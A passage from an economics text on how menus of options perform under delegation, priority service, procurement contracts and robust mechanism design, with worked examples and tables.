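The designer often cannot charge agents for the options they choose. A hospital, for example, cannot easily charge its own departments for a larger budget, but it can decide which budgets they may choose from. Economists call this a delegation problem, and Bengt Holmström analysed the standard version in 1977.

Suppose the planner's ideal decision for type θ is y = θ, while the agent wants θ + b. Types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each party loses the square of the decision's distance from their own ideal. (The earlier quadratic model used half the square, so its losses were half as large.) Without delegation, the planner's best decision is ½, and the planner's average loss is the variance of types, 1/12 or about 0.083. If the agent chooses freely, every decision is too high for the planner by b, and the planner's loss is b².

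The planner can do better by setting a cap c. Types below c − b choose their own ideal, which costs the planner b² each, and higher types choose c. The average loss is

(c − b)b² + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3.

Its slope in c is b² − (1 − c)², so the best cap is c = 1 − b. Substituting this gives a loss of

b² − 4b³/3.

For b = 0.1, the cap is 0.9 and the loss is 0.0087, so delegation achieves 90% of the gain from full personalisation. The cap falls as b grows, and at b = ½ it equals the single decision the planner would make for everyone. All types then choose ½, so delegation gains nothing when b is ½ or more.

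Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give a rule for the cap that also applies when types are unevenly distributed. The cap should be the planner's ideal decision for the average type among the agents who choose it. Here those are the types above 1 − 2b, whose mean is 1 − b. This corresponds to the Lloyd-Max condition that each option should equal the mean type of its group.

The next table adds the best two-option menu, with options at ¼ + b² and ¾ − b², found by the same method. The figures are the planner's average loss, which would be 0.083 with a single decision.

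| Agent's bias b | Free choice | Free choice up to the best cap | Best two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.058 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

When interests coincide, going from two options to unlimited choice removes all of the remaining loss. When the conflict is b = 0.3, going from two options to every decision below the cap removes only 6% of the remaining loss, and unlimited choice does worse than no delegation. Long menus are therefore worth less when the conflict is greater. Information about types becomes more valuable, because a planner who knew each type would lose nothing.

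Payments would solve the problem. If the planner charged the agent 2b per unit of y and returned the money as a lump sum, the agent would minimise (y − θ − b)² + 2by and choose y = θ. The loss therefore comes as much from the lack of payments as from the conflict.

### Why removing options can raise welfare

An extra option helps if the agents who switch to it are the ones the planner would have moved. Suppose b = 0.1, the cap is 0.9, and the planner considers also allowing y = 1. Agents with types above 0.85 would switch, because 1 is closer to what they want, but the planner wants only those above 0.95 to switch. The harm from the types between 0.85 and 0.95 exceeds the benefit from the types above 0.95, so allowing the extra option raises the average loss.

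Removing options from the middle of the range hurts the planner in this example. Agents who would have chosen a decision inside the gap move to its nearer edge, some up and some down. Their average bias stays at b, but the scatter adds g²/12 to the planner's loss from these agents, where g is the width of the gap.

Gaps in the menu can be useful in other settings. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) characterises the best set of permitted decisions for a wide range of preferences and shows that a single unbroken interval is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the planner's. Ball and Gao summarise a model by Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano in which the agent's bias changes with type. If it changes strongly enough, the best menu contains exactly two decisions instead of an interval, although the planner could allow any number.

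Gaps can also encourage agents to find out their own types. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent can learn θ by exerting effort. An agent who learns nothing picks a safe middle option, so if the bias is small, the planner removes that option and those near it. Choosing without information is then worse for the agent, who puts more effort into learning. Removing the safe option hurts the planner when the agent is unbiased, because they share the same favourite. With a slightly biased agent, the planner can remove the agent's favourite and keep a decision closer to its own. The planner therefore prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, under certain conditions on how much effort learning takes.

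Handing decisions to someone with different interests can also make up for a shortage of options. Melumad and colleagues consider a planner who needs work from two agents and whose contracts can list only a limited number of cases. The planner can contract with both agents directly, or hire one as a manager who contracts with the other. The manager tends to buy too little from the other agent in order to pay less. But the manager can use everything they know when deciding, whereas the planner would receive only a coarse report. Melumad and colleagues prove that, for any limit on the number of cases, hiring the manager is at least as profitable as contracting with both agents directly, provided that the planner can observe the manager's own contribution to the work and the agents do not collude. If the planner can observe only the agents' total output, contracting with both directly can be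 better.

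## What share of the gain a two-option menu secures

Economists have proved separate guarantees for the share of the gain that a two-option menu secures, mostly between 50% and 75%. The percentages are hard to compare because some are relative to the full-information benchmark and others to the best menu possible under private information.

### Two classes split at the average

McAfee started from California's rolling blackouts, which spared a few users such as hospitals and hit everyone else regardless of how much they needed the power. A simple alternative is priority service with two classes, in which the utility chooses whom to cut off at random only within each class.

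In the earlier example, where values and chances of service both range evenly from 0 to 1, two equal-sized classes secure 75% of the gain. Customers in the lower class have an average value of 1/4 and a 1/4 chance of service, while those in the upper class have an average value of 3/4 and a 3/4 chance. The average of value times chance of service is then ½(1/16 + 9/16) = 5/16, compared with 1/4 under random service and 1/3 with unlimited classes.

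The utility does not need to know any customer's value. If it charges ¼ for priority, which raises the chance of service by ½, customers with values above ½ buy it and the others don't.

McAfee proves that, for many other distributions, splitting customers at their average value secures at least half of the gain from unlimited classes over random service. The benchmark is full information, which unlimited classes match at the right prices. Both distributions, of values and of service probabilities, must meet two conditions. If F is the fraction of the population below a given point and f is the density there, then

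- F/f must rise from the bottom of the distribution to the top, and
- (1 − F)/f must fall.

If F describes how long light bulbs last, the second condition means that a bulb becomes more likely to fail in the next minute as it ages. Together, the conditions rule out distributions whose tails are heavier than exponential at either end. The uniform, normal and exponential distributions all satisfy both.

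### Why half the gain is guaranteed

The proof is simplest when values and service probabilities have distributions of the same shape. The share of the gain is then the variance between the two classes divided by the total variance. The quadratic model of the earlier sections has the same formula, so there too the best two-option menu secures at least half of the value of personalisation if types meet both conditions.

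The types are ordered from lowest to highest, with position z running from 0 to 1, and t(z) is the type at position z minus the mean type. The classes meet at position c, where t(c) = 0.

1. The lower class contributes ∫t² dz to the total variance, where the integral runs from 0 to c. Integrating by parts turns this into −2∫[z t′(z)] t(z) dz.
2. The term z t′(z) is just F/f, which rises by the first condition, and t(z) rises too. Two rising functions are positively correlated, so the average of their product is at least the product of their averages. This gives ∫t² dz ≤ −(2/c) × ∫z t′ dz × ∫t dz.
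3. Integrating by parts again shows that ∫z t′ dz = −∫t dz. The right-hand side is therefore (2/c)(∫t dz)², which is twice what the lower class contributes to the variance between classes.
4. The second condition gives the same result for the upper class. Adding the two shows that the total variance is at most twice the variance between classes.

McAfee's full proof applies these steps to two different distributions at once and does not extend naturally to three or more classes. The guarantee can't be improved, because step 2 holds with equality for the Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides.

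The next table shows the share of the gain that two classes secure when both distributions have the same shape. The last row is a heavy-tailed case.

| Distribution | Split at the mean | Best split |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 75% | 75% |
| Normal | 64% | 64% |
| Exponential | 58% | 65% |
| Laplace | 50% | 50% |
| Heavy-tailed (b = 0.4) | 17% | 20% |

When types are exponentially distributed, McAfee's formulas give a two-option menu split at the mean 1/(e − 1), or 58%, of the gain. The 74.6% printed in the paper must be an error, because no split secures more than 65%. Hoppe and colleagues' figures for the same case also imply 58%.

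### Heavy tails

The heavy-tailed types come from a family of distributions that McAfee constructed to show why the conditions matter. Each distribution is symmetric about its mean, and the chance that a type exceeds the mean by more than x is (x + 2ᵇ)^(−1/b), where b lies between 0 and ½. A higher b means heavier tails. When b = 0.4, the best upper class contains about 5% of the population, and two classes secure 20% of the gain.

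As b approaches ½, the share of the gain that a two-option menu secures falls to zero wherever the planner draws the boundary. The highest types become so extreme that the planner does better to separate them from the middle, but the single boundary then leaves the lowest types, who are just as extreme, in the same class as the middle ones. The same happens to the share with any fixed number of classes, because in this family each class can add at most 4 to the gain, while the gain from full personalisation grows without limit.

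A planner should therefore look at the tails before relying on a two-option menu. The average is enough to decide where the boundary goes, but not to judge whether two classes are adequate.

### When an intermediary collects the fees

A two-option menu that secures half of the gain can achieve a large part of total welfare. Hoppe and colleagues show that under McAfee's conditions, and with types that are never negative, two classes achieve at least three quarters of the total surplus from unlimited classes. This is because random matching already achieves at least half of that total, and two classes add at least half of the rest.

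Their main question is who receives the surplus when types are private and an intermediary charges for matching. A recruitment agency, for example, might match workers with employers. Each pair's output is the product of its two types, and the pair splits it equally. With two classes, the agency charges a fee for the upper one and matches everyone else at random for free. The table shows average results per pair when types on both sides are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

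| | Total surplus | Agency's revenue | Left for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random matching | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Two classes | 0.313 | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| Unlimited classes | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Workers and employers are best off with no classes, because finer matching adds less surplus than the agency collects in fees. They also do better with two classes than with unlimited ones. Hoppe and colleagues prove that this second result holds whenever F/f is increasing and higher types are at least as common as lower ones. A planner who returned the fees to the participants could avoid this conflict and use as many classes as practical.

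The agency earns at least half as much from two classes as from unlimited classes if types meet the second of McAfee's conditions and higher types are never more common than lower ones. This guarantee can fail when high types are common. For instance, if a fraction x³ of the population has a type below x, two classes split at the mean bring in only 47% of the revenue from unlimited classes. The free class contains few very low types, so people will not pay much to avoid it.

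Queues show a similar pattern. In *Priority Queues and Consumer Surplus*, Lariviere (2019) finds that when customers differ only in their waiting costs, selling priority nearly always leaves them worse off as a group.

The welfare case for two classes in a queue is nevertheless strong. *Coverage, Coarseness, and Classification* analyses a single server whose customers differ in how much they value the service, and those who value it more also lose more from waiting. The planner posts a menu of prices and waiting times. As the system grows, the gain from adding more classes beyond two becomes negligible. Ozkan (2017), in *Essays on System Efficiency in Service Operations*, gives the full calculations and examples with up to five classes. In one example, where about four times as many customers arrive as the server can handle, two classes secure 78% of the gain that five would bring over a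 single queue. When both arrivals and the server's speed are 100 times higher, the figure is 95%.

The planner does this by giving most customers priority. A small low-priority class does much of the waiting, so dividing the priority customers further saves little. But the total gain also shrinks as the system grows. Moving from one class to two raises welfare by 4.8% in the small system and by only 0.09% in the large one, where even a single queue moves quickly.

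Two classes are also enough for a firm that maximises revenue, but it would put different customers in them. In another of Ozkan's examples, the planner serves about 95 customers per unit of time and gives 65 of them priority, while the firm serves 92 and gives priority to 53. It may therefore be safer for a planner to copy a firm's number of classes than its prices. The two-class result depends on waiting costs rising with the value of the service. If the customers who value the service most mind waiting least, further classes can remain worthwhile even in a large system.

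### Two contracts for a supplier

In procurement, the benchmark is usually the best menu under private information. William Rogerson studied this case in 2003, and *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts* (Chu and Sappington, 2007) explains and extends his result.

A buyer needs one unit of a good. The supplier knows its innate cost of production and can reduce that cost by y through effort, which has a disutility of y²/(4k). The net saving, y − y²/(4k), is largest at y = 2k, where it equals k. The buyer sees only the final cost, so it can't tell an efficient supplier from a hard-working one.

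Rogerson's menu has two contracts:

- Under the *fixed-price contract*, the supplier receives a set amount and keeps every euro it saves, so it makes the full effort.
- Under the *cost-reimbursement contract*, the buyer pays whatever the good costs to produce, so the supplier makes no effort and earns no rent.

Suppose k is €1 million and innate costs are spread evenly from €10 million to €20 million. The best fixed price is €10 million. A supplier with an innate cost of €10.4 million accepts it, cuts the cost to €8.4 million and is €0.6 million better off after accounting for the effort this takes. The buyer pays €0.4 million less than it would under reimbursement. Suppliers with innate costs above €11 million choose reimbursement.

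The two-option menu saves the buyer €50,000 on average compared with reimbursing everyone. The best unlimited menu would save about €67,000, so two options secure 75% of that gain. Rogerson proved that the share is never lower when costs are evenly spread. However, a buyer who knew the supplier's innate cost could demand full effort and pay only the supplier's costs and compensation for that effort, which would save €1 million every time. The two-option menu secures 5% of that saving, and the best unlimited menu less than 7%. The 75% figure is therefore no reason to forgo an accurate audit of the supplier's innate cost if one is available.

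The pair does much worse when high innate costs are common. Let the fraction of suppliers with an innate cost below x be ((x − 10)/10)^δ, with x in millions of euros. Costs are evenly spread when δ = 1, and higher values of δ make high costs more common. At δ = 4, half of the suppliers have innate costs above €18.4 million. A fixed price high enough to attract them would overpay all the cheaper suppliers. The best fixed price attracts only 2.6% of suppliers, and the pair secures 19% of the gain from the best menu.

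Chu and Sappington replace the fixed price with *cost sharing*. The buyer pays a lump sum plus a fraction α of the final cost, and the supplier keeps 1 − α of every euro it saves. The supplier's effort falls to 2k(1 − α), but cheaper suppliers also gain less from their advantage, so the buyer can afford to attract more expensive ones. When the range of costs is wide, their formulas give α = δ/(δ + 2) as the best fraction. At δ = 4, the buyer reimburses two thirds of the cost and attracts 20% of suppliers, and the menu secures 80% of the gain.

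| δ | Position of the median innate cost in its range | Fixed price and reimbursement | Cost sharing and reimbursement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 71% | 50% | 84% |
| 4 | 84% | 19% | 80% |
| 10 | 93% | 0.6% | 77% |

These are shares of the best menu's gain over reimbursement alone when the range of innate costs is at least 2δk. Both pairs secure a larger share when the range is narrower. Chu and Sappington prove that cost sharing with reimbursement always secures more than 2/e (about 73%) of the gain for this family of distributions. In their simulations with bell-shaped distributions, the share also exceeded 2/e.

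The profit-maximising seller of the previous section faces the same mathematical problem. If it could offer only a full unit or nothing, its best price would earn 75% of the profit from an unlimited menu. If it could choose the quantity, it would offer ⅔ of a unit and earn 89%. Reimbursement plays the same role as buying nothing, so each pair contains only one other option. The fixed-price pair does badly because that option always requires the maximum effort.

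### Telephone tariffs

Estimates from real markets can be much higher than these guarantees. The early mobile telephone companies that Miravete studied could earn about 97% as much profit from a single calling plan as from an unlimited number of plans. This was mainly because heavy users were rare, so a company could earn most of the possible profit by excluding the lightest users and offering everyone else one plan.

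The form of the plan mattered more than the number of plans. A single plan with only a monthly fee would have earned between 57% and 79% of the maximum, depending on the market, and one with only a per-minute price would have earned between 91% and 94%. A single plan with both would have earned 97%.

An earlier version, *Are All Those Calling Plans Really Necessary?* (2004), estimated that by not adding a plan, companies gave up an average of 33 cents per subscriber, or 4% of the profit from a full tariff. For companies that already had three plans, the figures were 13 cents and 0.6%.

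These percentages are ratios of profit levels, not shares of the gain from adding plans. In the markets where companies offered one plan, adding a second raises profit from about 96.6% to 99.0% of the maximum, which is 71% of the available gain. That share lies between the figures for normal and uniform types. None of these estimates measures the welfare customers lost because companies excluded light users or set prices above cost.

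### When a second contract changes everything

In some settings no guarantee of this kind exists, even for the best single option. *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) considers an employer who pays an agent according to results. The agent chooses among n actions, which the employer can't see. Each action has a cost to the agent, and the probability of each outcome depends on the action and the agent's type. A contract lists a payment for every outcome. Payments can't be negative, so the employer can't charge an agent for taking a generous contract.

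They construct a case with three types in which the best menu earns on the order of n times as much as the best single contract. As the number of actions grows, the single contract therefore secures a vanishing fraction of the menu's profit. The menu needs only two contracts:

- The first type produces something valuable if it makes a costly effort. The best way to encourage this is to pay for a side effect of the effort that has no value to the employer.
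- The second type produces the same side effect without any effort. A single contract that pays for it therefore gives the second type a large payment for almost nothing, which wipes out the profit from the first.
- The second contract pays for an outcome that only the second type can produce. The employer makes no profit on it, but it draws the second type away from the first contract.

The third type makes up nearly the whole population and can't produce anything valuable. Its only role is to stop the employer from paying for the outcome in which nothing happens.

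The second contract is useful only because it draws certain people away from the first, so a planner who judged it by the profit it earned would remove it and lose nearly everything. In the guarantees for two classes, by contrast, an extra option was useful because it suited some people better.

Longer menus may also be necessary. In another of their examples, agents have just two actions but there are T types, and the best menu earns on the order of log T times as much as the best single contract. That menu has a separate contract for every type that can produce something valuable.

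Even the best menu can earn the employer far less than knowing each agent's type would. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020), in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, show that this gap can be on the order of n log T, and that its order can't be higher if all types are equally common and have the same action costs.

These are constructed worst cases, and they concern the employer's profit, not total welfare. But they show that the positive results rely on an ordering of types, which the employer's problem lacks. In the models of matching, procurement and telephone pricing, types lie along a single line, and higher types always gain more from moving up the menu (or, for suppliers, always gain less). Neighbouring types can then share an option without losing much, and anyone who switches options does so in a predictable direction. Without that ordering, a payment that motivates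 one type can be a windfall for another.

A simple pair of contracts performs well in Chu and Sappington's model, where suppliers choose their effort in secret but can be ranked by innate cost. Hidden effort is therefore not what makes a two-option menu perform poorly. Being able to rank types does not guarantee good performance, since McAfee's heavy-tailed types can also be ranked and two options do poorly there.

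## Worst-case menus when agents gain from misreporting

A seller or buyer who faces a conflict of interest decides how far to distort a menu by comparing the rents this saves with the surplus it destroys, and that comparison depends on how common each type is. A pension fund that didn't know the distribution of types could still limit every member's loss, because members picked the options the fund would have picked for them. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a supplier who gains by overstating its costs, because the supplier doesn't pick the option the buyer would have picked for it.

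Economists again treat the problem as a game against an adversary. The buyer posts a menu, the adversary sets whatever the buyer does not know, and each supplier then takes the option it likes best.

The best menu depends on how the buyer measures harm. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) compares three measures for a seller with one item and one buyer. Suppose the buyer's valuation lies between 1 and 10.

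- Maximin sets a price of 1. The seller always earns 1, but misses 9 if the valuation is 10.
- Minimax regret draws a price at random between 3.68 and 10. The seller never misses more than 3.68 on average, but earns nothing if the valuation is below 3.68.
- Maximising the worst ratio of revenue to the valuation spreads the random price from 1 to 10. The seller earns 30% of the valuation on average, whatever it is.

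### A supplier with two possible costs

Suppose a buyer values q units at 4q − q²/2, and the supplier's cost per unit is either 1 or 2. The efficient quantity is three units at the low cost, which gives a surplus of 4.5, and two units at the high cost, which gives a surplus of 2. A buyer who knew the supplier's cost would pay no more than that cost and keep the whole surplus.

If only the supplier knows the cost, a buyer who takes x units from the high-cost supplier must leave the low-cost one an information rent of x, since the two costs differ by 1 per unit. The low-cost quantity should stay at three, so the buyer gains

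4.5 − x if the cost is low, and 2x − x²/2 if it is high.

The rules differ only in their choice of x. If the two costs are equally likely, the average gain is highest at x = 1. Maximin maximises the gain in the high-cost case, where the buyer gains less, and so sets x = 2. The buyer's regret is x if the cost is low and (2 − x)²/2 if it is high. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, so minimax regret sets x = 3 − √5, or about 0.76.

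| Menu | Gain if cost is low | Gain if cost is high | Average gain, equal odds | Average total surplus, equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 4.50 | 2.00 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Best menu, odds known | 3.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Minimax regret | 3.74 | 1.24 | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Maximin | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 3.25 |

Knowing the supplier's cost is worth 0.75 more to the buyer than knowing only the odds. Knowing the odds is worth 0.25 to a buyer who would otherwise use maximin, and 0.01 to one who would otherwise use minimax regret.

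Minimax regret does so well here partly by luck. Its menu is the one a buyer would choose if they thought the chance of a low cost was 55%, which is close to the true 50%. If the true chance were 10%, minimax regret would yield 1.49, maximin 2.05 and the best menu 2.06. If it were 90%, they would yield 3.49, 2.45 and 4.05 respectively.

### A guarantee on payments

When a buyer needs exactly one unit, the natural measure is the expected payment. In the earlier example, Rogerson's pair of contracts, a fixed price or cost reimbursement, secured 75% of the best menu's gain, but that figure assumed a particular formula for how much suppliers dislike effort. Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, drops the formula. The buyer knows how innate costs are distributed but knows only a lower limit k on the supplier's net saving from effort, not the disutility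 of effort itself (Carroll, 2018, *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*). Garrett proves that offering a choice between a fixed price and cost reimbursement minimises the highest expected payment.

According to *Payoff implications of incentive contracting* (Garrett, 2021), which sets out a nearly identical model, the proof constructs disutility functions that are especially bad for the buyer. The argument is easiest to follow with the earlier numbers, where innate costs are spread evenly from €10 million to €20 million, k is €1 million, and the fixed price is €10 million.

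1. **The pair has a guarantee.** If the net saving is exactly €1 million, the same suppliers as before, those with innate costs up to €11 million, accept the fixed price. The buyer again saves €50,000 on average, whatever the disutility function looks like. If the net saving is larger, more suppliers leave reimbursement for the cheaper fixed price, and the buyer saves more. A net saving of €2 million raises the figure to €200,000.
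2. **No scheme guarantees more.** Suppose each euro of cost reduction takes 90 cents' worth of effort, up to a reduction of €10 million. The net saving is still €1 million. A supplier whose innate cost is one euro lower can reach the same final cost with 90 cents less effort, so the buyer must leave it 90 cents more rent. Under a fixed price it would get a full euro more. Even a buyer who knew this disutility function could therefore save only €56,000. As effort comes to cost nearly a euro per euro, with larger reductions to keep the net saving at €1 million, the figure falls towards €50,000. (The reductions eventually exceed the innate cost, which the model allows.)
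3. **Schemes that tie do not dominate.** Take another scheme with the same guarantee, under which a higher final cost never brings a lower payment. To match the pair against the suppliers in step 2, it must pay about €10 million even for the deepest cost reductions, and must cover the full cost of suppliers above €11 million. It is then at least as generous as the pair at every final cost. Now suppose suppliers can cut costs by €10 million with almost no effort. Under the pair, they all accept the fixed price. If the other scheme is more generous anywhere, it pays some of them more than €10 million and none of them less.

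Garrett shows that for some parameters other schemes tie with the pair, but none of them weakly dominates it. A scheme that did would pay no more than the pair for every disutility function and less for at least one.

A menu designed for one disutility function can do badly under another. The best unlimited menu for the original formula saves €67,000 if the formula is right. If effort costs 90 cents per euro instead, the same menu saves about €28,000, because some suppliers collect payments meant to reward effort without making any effort. The second figure assumes a flat €10 million for final costs below the range the menu was designed for. The pair saves €50,000 in both cases.

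### Choosing among menus with the same guarantee

A designer often has a reasonable estimate of the distribution but needs approval from someone who distrusts it. *Robust Procurement* (Mishra, Patil and Pavan, 2026) gives the example of oil and gas contracts, which must remain viable under conservative price assumptions. The designer in the paper first keeps only the menus with the highest guaranteed gain for the buyer, then uses the estimate to choose among them.

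Many menus pass the first step. In the two-cost example, the adversary can make the supplier's cost high, which limits the buyer's gain to the total surplus of 2. A buyer who orders two units for a payment of 4 gains 6 − 4 = 2 from either supplier. This constant menu attains the highest possible guarantee, even though the buyer learns nothing about the supplier. So does any menu in which the high-cost supplier delivers two units and the low-cost supplier delivers between two and four, as long as the low-cost supplier's rent is 2.

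The second step is more informative when there are many possible costs. Suppose the designer believes that costs are evenly spread from 1 to 2. Without the need for approval, the best menu buys 5 − 2θ units from a supplier with cost θ, so the quantity falls from three units to one as cost rises. The guarantee requires buying at least two units from every supplier. Mishra and colleagues show that if only the distribution of costs is in doubt, the designer should keep the original menu and add this floor, buying the larger of 5 − 2θ and 2 units.

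| Menu, costs spread from 1 to 2 | Average gain | Guaranteed gain | Average total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 3.17 | 2.00 | 3.17 |
| Best menu for the estimate | 2.17 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| The same menu with a floor | 2.08 | 2.00 | 3.13 |
| Efficient quantity from everyone | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.17 |
| Two units from everyone | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

If the estimate is right, the second step recovers half of the 0.17 that the constant menu loses. The floor also raises total surplus because it undoes part of the original menu's distortion.

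If demand may also be lower than estimated, the floor can be too little protection. The buyer might then buy too much from suppliers with intermediate costs, so the designer may have to cut those quantities below their levels in the original menu.

When the good has a market of its own, a regulator can set prices instead of quantities and let demand determine how much the firm sells. Both methods offer the same guarantee. Under the designer's estimate, setting quantities does better when the best markups are large, and setting prices does better when demand is very uncertain. Without the approval requirement, setting prices always does better in this model.

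### The objection from ties

Carroll reports Tilman Börgers's objection that a menu can be optimal under maximin and still be weakly dominated. The order of two units for 4 is an example. Buying a third unit from the low-cost supplier, for a total payment of 5, leaves the buyer's gain in the high-cost case unchanged and raises it from 2 to 2.5 in the low-cost case. The two menus rank equally under maximin because only the worst case counts. A proof that a simple menu is maximin-optimal is therefore weak evidence that anyone should use it. Carroll answers that studying simple maximin-optimal menus can still be instructive, which is true but doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

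Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, proposes breaking the ties by giving the designer a ranked list of beliefs. The designer uses each belief only to choose among menus that the earlier ones leave tied. Types that hurt the designer more must come earlier in the list. A menu that is optimal for such a list makes the worst result as good as possible, then the second worst, and so on.

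It is not enough to rule out dominated menus. With two types, doing so leaves a single menu, but with three it still permits a menu that gives the middle type the same quantity as the lowest. The ranking of beliefs removes this possibility. Pavan, in *Robust Contract Design*, restates the result for procurement, where the argument runs from the highest cost down:

1. The highest-cost supplier comes first, so the buyer takes the efficient quantity and leaves no rent.
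2. This fixes the smallest rent the buyer can leave the supplier with the next-highest cost. With the rent fixed, the buyer gains most by maximising total surplus, which again means the efficient quantity.
3. The same reasoning applies at each lower cost. Cutting a high-cost quantity would save rent later in the list, but would hurt the buyer in a case that takes priority.

The refined menu therefore achieves the full-information level of total surplus for every type. Kambhampati obtains the same efficiency result for single-item auctions, where the bidder with the highest valuation always wins.

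The designer's own gain can be far below the full-information benchmark. In the two-cost example, the refined menu is the maximin row of the table, with an average gain of 2.25 against 3.25 under full information. The shortfall grows when there are more possible costs. With 11 evenly spaced costs from 1 to 2, the buyer never gains more than 2.05, and as the spacing shrinks, the gain approaches 2 whatever the cost. The supplier receives all the extra surplus, and the buyer does no better than by ordering two units from everyone. In this limit, the menu with a floor dominates the efficient one, since it gives the buyer more whenever the cost is below 1.5 and the same otherwise. Kambhampati's refinement therefore answers the objection well for a planner who values total surplus, but a buyer concerned with its own gain has good reason to use even a rough estimate of the cost distribution.

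Efficiency also fails for public goods. Suppose a firm produces a good that everyone can use and charges people according to their reported valuations. If enough people value the good highly, no single report affects whether the firm should produce it, so the firm can't charge people with high valuations more than people with low ones. Cases with many high valuations then bring in little revenue and move up the list, which gives the firm a reason to produce less often in other cases. In large populations, with a constant cost per person, the firm is likely to produce the good only if nearly everyone values it highly.

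Rules based on ratios or regret can also avoid the ties. Pavan describes a result by Bergemann, Heumann and Morris for a buyer who wants to guarantee the largest possible fraction of the full-information surplus. Suppose the buyer values q units at 2√q and offers half of that, √q, for them. A supplier with unit cost θ maximises √q − θq by supplying 1/(4θ²) units. The buyer then gains 1/(2θ), which is half of the full-information surplus of 1/θ, whatever θ is. No other payment rule guarantees more than half. For other value functions with constant elasticity, the guaranteed fraction varies but is always at least 1/e (about 37%), provided each supplier's unit cost is constant.

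Minimising the largest regret leads to a familiar form of regulation, a price cap. Yingni Guo and Eran Shmaya consider a regulator who cares only about consumers and knows neither a monopolist's costs nor the demand it faces. As Pavan explains, the regulator minimises the largest regret by setting the cap at half the highest possible valuation. If all consumers have that valuation and production is free, they pay half of it to the firm. If the unit cost is just above the cap, the firm produces nothing and consumers lose a surplus of almost the same size.

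### Knowing only part of the type

Garrett's buyer knew the distribution of innate costs but not suppliers' attitudes to effort. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, study this kind of partial knowledge more generally. In one of their examples, a government allocates public housing and health care. It can use income and employment data to estimate how needs are distributed, but not how people weigh housing against health care. It could offer packages that trade one for the other, or run two separate programmes in which these weights don't matter.

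Zhang and Zhou call a rule *knowledge-based* if it depends only on the characteristics whose distribution the designer knows. They assume that the unknown characteristics affect people's choices but not the designer's assessment of the outcome. A paternalistic government, for instance, might care about needs but not about how each person weighs the two services. Learning the weights could still help by making it easier to get people to report their needs honestly.

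Their main theorem gives a condition under which the designer can ignore the unknown characteristics without lowering the guarantee. The condition concerns the weights that, at each level of need, make honest reporting hardest to achieve. Under the best knowledge-based rule, honesty among people with these weights must ensure honesty among everyone else. If it does, the adversary can give the whole population these weights, and even a designer who knew this could do no better than the knowledge-based rule, so no rule has a higher guarantee.

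The condition holds in the housing and health care model, so separate programmes are optimal under maximin. It also covers a result by Alexander Frankel about a school that does not know its teachers' grading preferences. Telling each teacher how many of each grade to give is optimal for the school in the worst case.

The theorem shows only that, while the distribution of people's weights on the two services is unknown, a government can't raise the guarantee by asking people to reveal their weights through their choices. Information about the weights may still be useful, because a government that learned how people weigh the services might find a package that improves on separate programmes.

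## When predicting a person's type beats letting the person choose

So far the planner has learned about types mainly from what agents choose. It could instead predict an agent's type from facts it can observe, such as age, income or past behaviour, and assign a decision without asking. Many services advertised as personalised work this way. The prediction may be wrong, whereas agents choosing from a menu know their own types but have only a few decisions to pick from.

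### How accurate the prediction has to be

In the quadratic model, giving quantity q to type θ loses ½(θ − q)². Let p be the average type among people with the same observed traits. A planner who knows only these traits does best to assign q = p, and the average loss is then

½E[(θ − p)²] = ½(1 − R²)Var(θ),

where R² is the share of the variance in types that the prediction explains. The best single decision loses ½Var(θ). Assigning by prediction therefore secures exactly R² of the gain from full personalisation, and it beats a menu if R² is higher than the share that the menu secures.

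When types are evenly spread, n options achieve 1 − 1/n² of the gain. A prediction must explain more than 75% of the variance in types to beat two options, 89% to beat three and 94% to beat four. This requires a correlation between predicted and actual types of 0.87 for two options and 0.97 for four. These thresholds are high because even a choice between two options shows whether an agent is in the upper or lower half of the range, which explains three quarters of the variance.

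The thresholds are lower when the distribution of types is one for which a short menu secures less of the gain. For a normal distribution, they are 64% for two options and 88% for four. In McAfee's heavy-tailed example, two options secured only 20% of the gain, so even a modest prediction would do better. The thresholds are also lower when people differ in several independent traits. The best two-option menu then separates people by only one trait, so it secures 37.5% of the gain with two evenly spread traits and 15% with five, whereas a prediction can adjust the decision for all the traits. Tastes vary in many ways, which may be one reason film and shopping sites rely so heavily on prediction.

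The comparison assumes that agents know their own types. Suppose instead that their beliefs explain only 80% of the variance in types and are evenly spread. A menu of two options then achieves 60% of the gain from full tailoring (80% of 75%), so a prediction does better if it explains more than 60% of the variance.

It also assumes that agents want what the planner wants. In the earlier delegation example, each agent wanted a decision b higher than the planner's ideal. Letting agents choose freely up to the best cap secures a fraction 1 − 12b² + 16b³ of the gain. To beat delegation, a prediction must therefore explain more than about 90% of the variance when b = 0.1, but only 65% when b = 0.2 and 35% when b = 0.3. At b = 0.5, any informative prediction is better than letting agents choose.

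The planner can also lose the benefit of a good prediction by using it without adjustment. Suppose a test score equals a person's type plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. The score then explains half of the variance in types. But if the planner sets each person's quantity equal to their score, the loss is half the variance of the error, which is as large as the loss from a single decision for everyone. To halve that loss, the planner has to move each score halfway back towards the average.

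Measured accuracy can also understate how well a prediction captures a person's true type, because planners usually test predictions against survey answers, which are noisy. If true types account for 60% of the variance in the answers, even a perfect prediction of type would have an R² of only 0.6. The planner should therefore divide the measured R² by 0.6 before comparing it with the thresholds above.

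### Different menus for different groups

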